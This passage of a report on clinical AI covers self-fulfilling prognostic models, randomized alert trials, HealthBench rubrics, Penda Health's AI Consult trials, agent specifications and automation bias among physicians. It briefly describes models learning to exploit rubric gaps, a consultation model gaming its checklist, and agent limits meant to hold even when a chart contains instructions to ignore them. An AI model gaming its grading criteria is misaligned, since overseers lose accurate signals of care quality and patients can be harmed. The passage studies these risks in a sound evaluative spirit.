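| Before the model, everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |
| After the model, only slow tumors treated | 60 | 20 | 80 | 0.71 |

When a model gives only two different scores, its AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Before the change, 60 of the 100 survivors had slow tumors and 60 of the 100 patients who died had fast ones, so the AUROC was (0.60 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.60. The model then caused 20 additional deaths. Afterwards, 60 of the 80 survivors had slow tumors and 80 of the 120 patients who died had fast ones, so the AUROC rose to (0.75 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.71.

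van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this can happen in a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. The effect of a change in AUROC then depends on the old policy and on whom the hospital now treats.

| Whom the hospital treats now | Whom it treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
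|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a bad predicted outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a bad predicted outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row covers many early-warning systems. If a model finds patients at high risk and a new treatment saves them, fewer patients with high scores have the predicted outcome and the AUROC falls. A hospital that switches off any model whose AUROC declines could therefore discard one that is saving lives.

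Calibration gives a better warning in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted that 40 percent of patients with fast tumors would survive and only 20 percent did. A second theorem generalizes this. In this setting, if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, it had no effect on patients' outcomes, because its use either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

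The usual response to poor calibration is to refit the model on recent data. In the example, a refitted model would predict 20 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, which would be correct as long as nobody treated them. Every measure of accuracy would look good, and the hospital would have no recent patients whose survival could show that the treatment worked.

The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, and van Amsterdam and colleagues don't document a hospital where such harm occurred. Their simulations suggest that the harm doesn't require extreme treatment effects, though the simulations use the same simple setting as the proofs. Real hospitals treat some patients and not others, and their models use many features, so the table of AUROC changes is a guide to what can go wrong, not a test to apply directly. But doctors do use predictions this way, and some prognostic scores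 for small cell lung cancer exist to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment.

### What inspection can find

One argument for employing informaticists is that someone who understands both the medicine and the software can foresee the harm a system will cause. The pneumonia rule is the best support for this, because people who knew the work could predict how doctors would respond without any special data. But they were practicing emergency doctors, and the prediction required no technical skill beyond understanding how the score worked. They also could not tell how common the problem would be, and the national data suggest it was less common than many of them feared.

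The researchers at Penn foresaw the kinds of delay that occurred and provided two ways around the alert. The delays still happened because the researchers could not know how many clinicians would give up instead of calling the pharmacist. Inspection worked better after the alert went live, because someone who reads the chart can usually connect a blocked order to the three days the patient then goes without the drug.

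Reading charts would probably not have revealed the 27 extra deaths at Yale's non-teaching hospitals. All the patients had injured kidneys, many were old and seriously ill, and more than 8 percent would have died anyway. If the alerts caused the extra deaths, each would have looked like the death of a very sick patient. Inspecting the design would not have helped either. The ethics committees classed the trial as minimal risk, and the researchers had deliberately left the riskiest treatment out of the order set. Even with all the data, the researchers couldn't find the cause.

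A self-fulfilling prediction is easier to catch before a model is in use than afterward, when someone who watches only its AUROC would be wrongly reassured. Before a hospital uses a model to withhold treatment, a reviewer can ask which patients in the training data received that treatment, and whether it helped those with the worst predicted outcomes. An informaticist is well suited to ask this because it takes some knowledge of both cancer and statistics.

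No account of these cases credits an informaticist with discovering the harm, though some team members may have had that training. The Yale group came mostly from nephrology and biostatistics, with help from the data analysts who built the alert into the EHR. The cases suggest that expert inspection helps find harms with a visible mechanism, and that a hospital needs a comparison group to detect a modest increase in an already common event.

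### Randomized tests of alerts

A before-and-after comparison of deaths would mix the alert's effect with the effects of everything else that changed. Randomization avoids this by giving the alert to some patients or clinicians and not to others during the same period. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomization for prediction models and criticize American and European regulators for guidance that focuses on monitoring the models' accuracy.

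The EHR can automate much of a trial. At Yale, it checked each patient's eligibility, assigned the patient to a group and recorded silent alerts for the control group. Nobody had to recruit patients, and the ethics committees waived individual consent because they believed an alert could do little harm. Wilson and colleagues concluded that this belief was wrong for the alert they tested.

Researchers also have to decide what to randomize. If they randomize patients, as at Yale, the same doctor sees the alert for some patients and not others, and may start looking for kidney injury in all of them, which would make a real effect look smaller. Randomizing clinicians, as at Penn, reduces this problem, but hospital patients often see many clinicians. In the Yale trial, a typical patient's alerts reached seven. Randomizing whole wards or hospitals avoids the problem, but the trial then needs more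 wards or hospitals. A health system that already plans to introduce an alert in stages can randomize the order, as the Dutch intensive care units did with their drug interaction warnings.

Even a good trial can miss a moderate harm. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in deaths from 8.6 to 15.6 percent, researchers need about 680 patients, slightly fewer than the two non-teaching hospitals had. For a rise from 8.6 to 10 percent, they need about 13,500, more than twice as many as in the whole Yale trial. A single small hospital can't collect that many patients in a reasonable time, so it has to join a larger trial or rely on other hospitals' results. Safety boards for larger trials should also examine each hospital separately and allow for the false alarms that extra comparisons produce.

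Most hospitals "wouldn't systematically test these things," Wilson said in Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021). The group's next design, *Learning alerts for acute kidney injury*, tests whether a model can predict which patients an alert will help. The model scores each patient by expected benefit. In one group, alerts go out for patients with high scores but not for those with low scores, and in the other group the researchers reverse this. If the scores are right, patients in the reversed group should do worse. All four hospitals in the trial are teaching hospitals, so it can't show whether the alerts really increased deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals in the earlier trial.

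## Writing objectives for language models

Anyone can check a hand-written rule by reading its conditions, but a language model's objective is spread over several places. Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft replies to patients. The model's developer trained it to give answers that people or other software rated highly, and the hospital can't change that training. The hospital writes a prompt, the instructions the model receives with each patient's message. Somebody also writes criteria for judging the drafts, and developers may use similar criteria in training. The software around the model sets limits, such as which records it can open and whether it can send a reply or only save a draft.

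People have to specify different things for a model that generates text than for a predictive model. For a predictive model, Ko (2026) lists the target, threshold and alert burden among the things to settle. For a model that generates text, the list includes the boundaries of the task, the sources behind each answer, human checks, and limits on changing the record or acting alone.

A prompt can also be much shorter than a rule. The writer of the live-vaccine rule had to decide whether a steroid cream counts as immunosuppression. A language model told in one line to warn about live vaccines for immunosuppressed patients will probably handle the cream correctly. But nobody at the hospital chose that answer, and the model may answer differently for the next patient. Much of the informaticist's work therefore shifts from listing conditions in advance to judging the model's output.

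### Physicians' scoring criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a large attempt to write down how physicians judge language models' answers to health questions. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message for a model to answer. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a Chinese successor, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for these conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The criteria for each conversation make up its rubric.

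As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion has a point value, which is positive for something a good answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The values run from −10 to +10. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, acts as the grader and marks each criterion as met or not met. The score for an answer is then

score = points for the criteria it meets / total of all the positive points

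Suppose a patient who takes warfarin writes that a walk-in clinic has just prescribed her trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, and asks whether she can take both. A physician might write the following rubric, which is invented and not from HealthBench.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains that the antibiotic can strengthen warfarin's effect | +8 |
| Advises the patient to have her clotting checked | +7 |
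| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +5 |
| Advises stopping warfarin without asking a clinician | −8 |

The second criterion is sensible, but it leaves out the timing. An answer could score 20 out of 20 by explaining the interaction, listing the signs of bleeding, and telling the patient to have her clotting checked at her next routine appointment. If that appointment is six weeks away, she could have a serious bleed before anyone tests her blood. A shorter answer might tell her only to call the clinic before taking the antibiotic, because it can make warfarin dangerously strong. That answer is safer, but it would score 8 out of 20.

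Adding "within a few days" to the criterion would fix this particular problem. A negative criterion can penalize harmful advice, but only if the physician thought of that kind of harm. Long answers also have an advantage because each extra paragraph may meet another criterion. A model trained on a rubric can learn to exploit these gaps, just as the consultation model that delayed its decisive instruction learned to exploit its checklist.

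### How often physicians agree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians about whether an answer met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. This is worse than it sounds, because the physicians marked criteria as met 77 percent of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree only about 35 percent of the time.

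Few of the disagreements arose because some physicians were stricter than others; missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0 percent of cases when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4 percent when the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2 percent when there was no uncertainty. Clearer conversations would therefore help, but missing or ambiguous context explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, most of which remains unexplained.

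GPT-4.1, the automated grader, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. It scored 0.71 on a measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria and has a maximum of 1. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the topic. This is a good reason to automate the grading, since paying physicians to grade every answer isn't practical. It isn't evidence that the criteria describe good care, because the grader and physicians can agree on whether an answer meets a criterion even when the criterion is badly written.

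### Criticisms and newer tests

*GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench because its physicians chose criteria and points without giving a clear rationale or linking them to the strength of the medical evidence. It proposes generating rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines instead. That would make the reasons for each criterion easier to trace, just as recording the source of a "6 months" cutoff helps whoever later edits the rule. But a guideline may recommend a test that the patient's clinic doesn't have.

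*ClinConsensus* tries to fit the rubric to a particular country, with 2,500 cases based on Chinese practice. Each case has 30 criteria, and an answer that meets fewer than 10 gets no credit. This threshold prevents a model from earning credit for a few easy criteria, but it could also give no credit to a short answer that tells the patient the one thing she needs to know.

HealthBench scores from 2025 are now mostly of historical interest. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that compares medical AI tests, ran eight models on HealthBench and dropped it because the scores barely distinguished the models. It kept a successor, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations with clinicians and adjusts scores for answer length.

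On this newer test, the ten highest-ranked models in the project's overall index had a median score of 69.1 out of 100 for communicating with patients, but 55.5 for clinical decisions and 47.0 for medical calculations. All ten did worse at planning treatment than at assessment and diagnosis. An overall ranking can hide large differences. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked sixth of 22 models in the index but scored 21.0 for safety and ethics, compared with 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra. Across the five tests in the index, 318 of the 338 tasks whose location the project could identify were set in the United States.

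### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Penda introduced hand-written decision rules in 2019 and 2020. Within a year, these and other improvements raised adherence to national guidelines from 40 percent to more than 90 percent, but the rules covered only some common conditions.

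In February 2024, Penda added a language model that commented on a clinician's notes at the press of a button. Clinicians used it in about 60 percent of visits. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues report a physician review of 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The model's advice followed local guidelines in 99 percent of cases, but the physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8 percent. At that rate, the chance of finding no harmful advice in 100 cases would be less than 1 in 1,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

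Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the next version, AI Consult, which Penda introduced in January 2025. It runs whenever a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions. The software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which returns a color, a reason and a suggested action:

- Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees a checkmark.
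- Yellow means moderate concerns, and the clinician can open the advice or ignore it.
- Red means a safety-critical problem, and the clinician has to acknowledge a pop-up before continuing.

The prompt is the specification. It describes Penda's clinics, summarizes the relevant guidelines, defines each category and gives examples of red, yellow and green responses. Penda's staff adjusted the thresholds mainly by rewriting these instructions and examples. They added examples to make missing vital signs trigger a red alert, because clinicians need vital signs to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered many red alerts at first. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed too much about how Penda's clinicians work, so the staff made this threshold more lenient.

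Penda changed much of the rest after testing and feedback. It first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. An early version showed nothing when there was no problem, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Penda added the green checkmark to fix this. After comments from clinicians, Penda stopped the model from requesting tests that its clinics don't have. Staff who shadowed clinicians found that responses had become too slow to be useful, so engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

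### Errors with and without the tool

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from January 30 to April 18, 2025. The study covered 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without. It reports 39,849 visits in total, although the visits in its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The physicians rated four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

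The error rates in this table are for the main period, from March 1. They are approximate because they are derived from the study's relative reductions and its estimates of errors avoided.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction, main period | Relative reduction, first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
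| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% | 4% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Penda's managers noticed that clinicians with the tool were often leaving problems unresolved. They tracked a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of any category was still red. It began at 35 to 40 percent in both groups. (For clinicians without the tool, the software ran the checks silently.)

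Penda then began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, clinical leaders discussed real cases in which a red alert had helped, and clinicians saw how their own left-in-red rates compared with their peers'. The left-in-red rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 percent among those without it. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts, because the share of their visits with a red alert on the first check fell from 45 to 35 percent.

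Active deployment probably helped, but the two periods differed in other ways. Penda was still improving the prompt and the software's speed in the first month, and by March the clinicians had more practice. Isolating the effect of coaching would require a trial that gives two groups the same tool and coaches only one.

The reviewers also saw only the notes. If a clinician asked an important question but didn't record the answer, the reviewers couldn't tell it had been asked. AI Consult reads notes and requests missing details, so it could improve the ratings more than it improved care. Notes were longer with the tool, and the median visit took 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 without it. Ratings by language models instead of physicians showed a larger reduction in treatment errors, of 19 to 22 percent. Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law may explain the larger reduction, since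 a language model had also guided the notes.

The physicians' agreement with each other about errors was only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect. Inconsistent ratings would tend to hide a real effect, so they don't explain the benefit, but they make the exact error rates less reliable. The tool's colors matched the physicians' ratings well for diagnosis, with errors in 46 percent of visits left in red, 35 percent in yellow and 21 percent in green. For tests, error rates barely differed by color, at 29, 33 and 31 percent respectively.

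Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after a visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI Consult group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and fewer than 40 percent of patients answered. Patients' behavior can also be a misleading measure of quality. Patients given inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9 percent) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3 percent). A system trained to keep patients from seeking care elsewhere might therefore learn to recommend unnecessary antibiotics.

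Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study. Korom and colleagues found no case in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm, but two patients died after the software had produced red alerts. One patient's clinician was in the group without the tool and couldn't see the alerts. The other patient died in the first month, when red alerts were not reliably visible. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, so independent evidence would be valuable.

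### The randomized trial

A trial with a more demanding outcome began four days later, on April 22, 2025, and ran until July 16. The Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI provided computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

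Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) in the AI Consult group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

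The notes improved again. In 2,000 visits that Kenyan family physicians reviewed, clinicians with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Antibiotic prescribing for fever and the diagnosis of high blood pressure did not detectably improve. As with the kidney alerts at Yale, clinicians changed what they recorded, but the main outcome did not detectably improve.

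The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92 percent safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4 percent at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The physicians thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28 percent of cases. The trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool, so it can't show what AI Consult would achieve with the coaching Penda used in March.

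Some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult in the earlier study. If they kept the habits they learned then, the trial would underestimate the tool's effect. GPT-4o is also well behind current models, though a better model wouldn't stop clinicians from ignoring good advice.

Some benefits would take longer than 14 days to appear. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes Njeri, a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Without the tool, she said, the child "would have just gone home." If the child had gone home and seemed well for two weeks, the visit would have counted as a success in the trial. This anecdote can't show how often the tool helps, but it is a reason to follow patients for longer.

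Researchers can also check the patient directly. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied language model advice to health workers at two Nigerian clinics. On-site physicians evaluated and treated the same patients, then compared the workers' plans from before and after the advice without knowing which was which. The researchers also ran laboratory tests for common conditions. This design makes researchers less likely to mistake better notes for better care.

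### Written limits for clinical agents

An agent is a language model that can take actions over several steps, such as opening a chart, checking a result and drafting an order. A prompt can include an instruction not to sign orders, but the agent may not follow it. Giving the agent no way to sign them is safer. A written specification for an agent lists such limits in a form that separate software can enforce.

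*The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) gives a sample specification for an agent that suggests drug doses. It contains two invariants, conditions that must hold whatever the agent does: every suggested dose must cite an approved drug reference, and information about one patient must never appear in a session about another. Before suggesting a dose, the agent's software must check the patient's allergies and current drugs, and block the suggestion if it finds a conflict. These rules hold even if the chart contains instructions to ignore them. The specification also names the committee responsible for it and the people who must approve changes.

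*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for osteoporosis care. Each AI tool has a card that lists its intended patients, inputs, exclusions and known failures. An agent can propose a next step, but the surrounding software permits only steps on a predefined pathway. The software could, for example, block a screening tool from running on a CT scan with settings outside the range developers tested.

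Such rules are most reliable when software can check them completely. Software can keep patients' records apart by controlling which charts the agent opens. It can also confirm that a dose has a citation, but the cited page may be about adults when the patient is a child. A check for drug conflicts covers only the drugs in the record, so it would miss the rituximab infusion from the private clinic. An agent that never suggested a dose would break none of Kumar and Jha's rules, even if a patient urgently needed a drug.

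Perfect enforcement can also be harmful. The alert at the University of Pennsylvania came close to blocking every suggestion that conflicted with a current drug, and four patients there got treatment late. Kumar and Jha accept that specifications will contain errors, but argue that a written one at least lets people trace a failure to a particular rule and its owner. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a technically correct safeguard can fail because it creates alert burden. Neither proposal has results from a hospital.

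Tests of current agents suggest that written instructions are not enough on their own. *InclusionMed* includes a test in which agents follow an operations handbook to handle insurance approvals and coordinate care in the American system. The best of the 22 models completed 25 percent of the tasks. In another test, agents work through 100 cases with 670 checkpoints in a simulated EHR, and a case counts as a success only if the agent passes all its checkpoints. The ten leading models failed about 14 percent of the checkpoints. With nearly seven checkpoints per case, an agent that failed 14 percent of them at random would complete fewer than 40 percent of cases. A hospital that looks only at the average checkpoint score could therefore greatly overestimate how often an agent completes a case.

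### Rubric writers and informaticists

Writing a rubric requires some of the same skills as writing a rule. The writer has to turn a clinical judgment into a statement that software can check, and imagine how a bad answer might pass. The criteria that physicians wrote for HealthBench are a kind of specification. If developers use them to train a model, the criteria can affect far more patients than one hospital's alerts.

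But rubric writers work from a conversation without seeing the clinic. A physician writing criteria for a primary care visit might reasonably give points for requesting a complete history. At Penda, the same standard produced too many red alerts. Staff could correct the standard because they knew how long visits lasted, what clinicians normally wrote down and which tests were available. No rubric for a conversation would include other important decisions, such as when to run the check, because they aren't about the content of the answer.

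HealthBench's physicians tended to disagree when information was missing, and someone who knows the clinic could also supply some of it. For the patient on warfarin, an informaticist could find out whether the hospital has a same-day clotting clinic and who answers its phone. If there is one, the rubric could require the model's answer to send her there.

Penda's experience supports the need for this local knowledge, but not the need for one person to have all of it. Its clinical quality team wrote the requirements and tested the tool with the IT team, and its EHR supplier helped build the tool. Korom and colleagues don't describe anyone's job as clinical informatics, but the work was much the same and included watching clinicians, adjusting thresholds and tracking which alerts they ignored.

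A hospital could combine the two kinds of work by writing its own small rubric. An informaticist might collect 50 real patient messages, ask local doctors, nurses and pharmacists what a good reply would include, test the model against those criteria, and repeat the test whenever the model or prompt changes. Fifty messages are too few to measure rare errors, but they could quickly reveal that a model keeps referring patients to a clinic that has closed.

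## Reviewing outputs and overseeing systems

When a hospital uses a language model to draft replies to patients, a clinician usually reads each draft before sending it. This case review can catch a wrong dose or a referral to a closed clinic. The hospital also needs to oversee the tool as a whole, because that catches different errors.

### One case and a thousand

Suppose 50 doctors each check 20 drafts a week, and 2 percent of the drafts leave out an urgent warning. The vendor then updates the model, and the share rises to 6 percent. Before the update, about 94 percent of the doctors would see at most one of these errors in a week. Afterward, about 66 percent still would. A doctor who finds one bad draft corrects it and has no reason to suspect that the model has changed. But across all 1,000 drafts, the errors have risen from about 20 a week to about 60, far too large a rise to be chance.

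Some errors show up only when outputs are compared across many patients. Suppose the model suggests a same-day appointment for 60 of 100 men with chest discomfort, but for only 40 of 100 women with the same symptoms. Each suggestion of a routine appointment may be defensible on its own, so the doctors approve them all, and nobody notices the difference until someone compares the totals. The extra deaths in Yale's trial of kidney alerts were just as hard to see one chart at a time.

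System oversight has the opposite weakness. Someone looking at a monthly error rate can't tell that the draft for this afternoon's patient overlooks her penicillin allergy. By the time the rate rises, some patients have already received bad advice. The rate also depends on case review, because the hospital can't count errors that doctors fix without recording them.

### Physicians reviewing a diagnostic AI

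Google's AMIE is a system of language models that interviews patients by text and proposes diagnoses. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a way for physicians to review its work without watching the conversation. Their version, g-AMIE, asks about symptoms and medical history but is not allowed to give the patient a diagnosis or personal medical advice. A second model checks each message for such advice and rewrites it if necessary. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a note with its proposed diagnoses and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reads and edits both, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

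Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians also had to avoid giving advice. Experienced physicians then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had done the interview, and a separate group of physicians graded the results.

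| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 7% | 20% | 17% |

g-AMIE did better than the human interviewers, but the review step added little to its work. By the graders' ratings, the reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Reviewers were good at correcting invented details, which appeared about as often in the human clinicians' notes. Many of their other edits shortened the notes, and the graders may not have valued that. Vedadi and colleagues also suggest that reviewers and graders had different readers in mind, such as the patient, the next doctor or the billing office.

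The 93 percent acceptance rate is weak evidence that the review was good. Graders approved of the reviewing physician's decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and they often thought the physician had not edited the notes appropriately. A hospital that tracked only how often its doctors accept drafts might miss these problems.

Physicians spent about 40 percent less time reviewing g-AMIE's work than physicians in an earlier study spent on full consultations by text, though a comparison across two studies is rough. The reviewing physicians found the work tiring, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long. The human interviewers had no training in withholding advice, which doctors are not normally asked to do, so the study probably underestimates their ability.

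Google has since tested AMIE with real patients instead of actors. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE interviewed people with urgent concerns at an academic primary care practice while a human supervisor watched in real time. No supervisor had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, and AMIE's diagnoses and plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's physicians. Real-time supervision is safer for a first test, but it loses the time savings that make reviewing the AI's work afterward attractive.

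### Undue trust in the machine

Case review works only if reviewers are willing to reject the machine's answer. Automation bias, first described in aviation, is undue trust in such answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

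Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70 percent of them did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. These physicians scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. If the flawed recommendations caused the whole difference, they lowered scores by about 23 points on each affected case. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians do worse with flawed advice than with no advice.

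Citations let a physician check a language model's answer, but physicians may still accept a wrong answer if they think a citation supports it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with a model's answer and its citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians also rated whether the citations supported the model's answer, and this rating mattered most when the physician was right and the model was wrong. In those cases, physicians kept their correct answer 23 of 25 times when they saw no support in the citations, but only 8 of 23 times when they thought a citation supported the model.

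These numbers are small, and nobody randomized which answers had convincing citations, so the questions with convincing ones may have been harder. A physician who checks the source and finds that it seems to agree is doing what a careful reviewer should do, but in 15 cases this did not protect a correct answer.

Physicians and models can also make the same mistake independently, because a misleading case may fool both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) accounted for this by running the AI silently when physicians worked without it. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 38.8 percent of consultations where the suggestion was hidden and 55.8 percent where it was visible. The 55.8 percent alone would greatly overstate automation bias. Even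 the 17-point difference could be due to chance, since the study had only 13 physicians. They included the correct diagnosis among their three choices 74.6 percent of the time with the AI and 62.3 percent without it. One of the authors' listed employers makes the tool.

Physicians who see poor AI advice can still make better decisions than the advice would produce if they always followed it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult written cases in which they had to choose amounts of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. A panel of five experts had already rated every possible choice. Physicians who saw the model's single recommendation made an optimal choice 56.3 percent of the time, but would have done so only 31.8 percent of the time if they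 had always followed it. Physicians without advice made an optimal choice 47.1 percent of the time, and chance could explain the difference between this and the 56.3 percent.

The physicians in this experiment copied some poor recommendations. But they often chose a plan with slightly more or less fluid or drug instead, and these neighboring plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further from the recommendation. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. This pattern may depend on the kind of decision, because a physician can improve a nearly right dose with a small change but usually has to replace a wrong diagnosis.

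Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, a chatbot interviewed some patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers tried to tell from the specialists' notes which patients had used it, and did no better than chance. The specialists probably didn't copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but the result would be the same if they had ignored it.

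### Making reviewers more careful

Having physicians form their own opinion first can reduce automation bias. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to a language model when they saw its explanation before making their own judgment. But answering first doesn't eliminate the bias, since the dermatology physicians did so and still gave up correct answers. Forming an opinion first also takes up much of the time that a draft is supposed to save.

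Another approach directs attention to the riskiest outputs. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial in which 72 physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a red, yellow or green signal for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped. Deliberately inserted errors may also be easier for other models to spot than mistakes that all the models tend to make.

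A hospital can test how carefully its reviewers check drafts by occasionally adding one with a known error to the queue, provided the software can't send it. The share of these errors that reviewers catch is a much better measure of case review than the share of all drafts they approve.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer needs the skill to recognize a bad answer, and people may lose a skill they rarely use. The first evidence from patient care came from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had begun using such a tool, but only on some days. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one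 adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after.

The patients in the second period were slightly younger, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas. The decline remained after adjusting for age and sex. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Co-author Yuichi Mori told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the effect and that there was "no established solution" for it.

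A newer study, which Mori also worked on, did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

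| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After removing the AI and adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no detectable change from the starting level in either the inexperienced or the experienced doctors. The results don't rule out a small loss among the experienced doctors, but a loss as large as the one in Poland looks unlikely.

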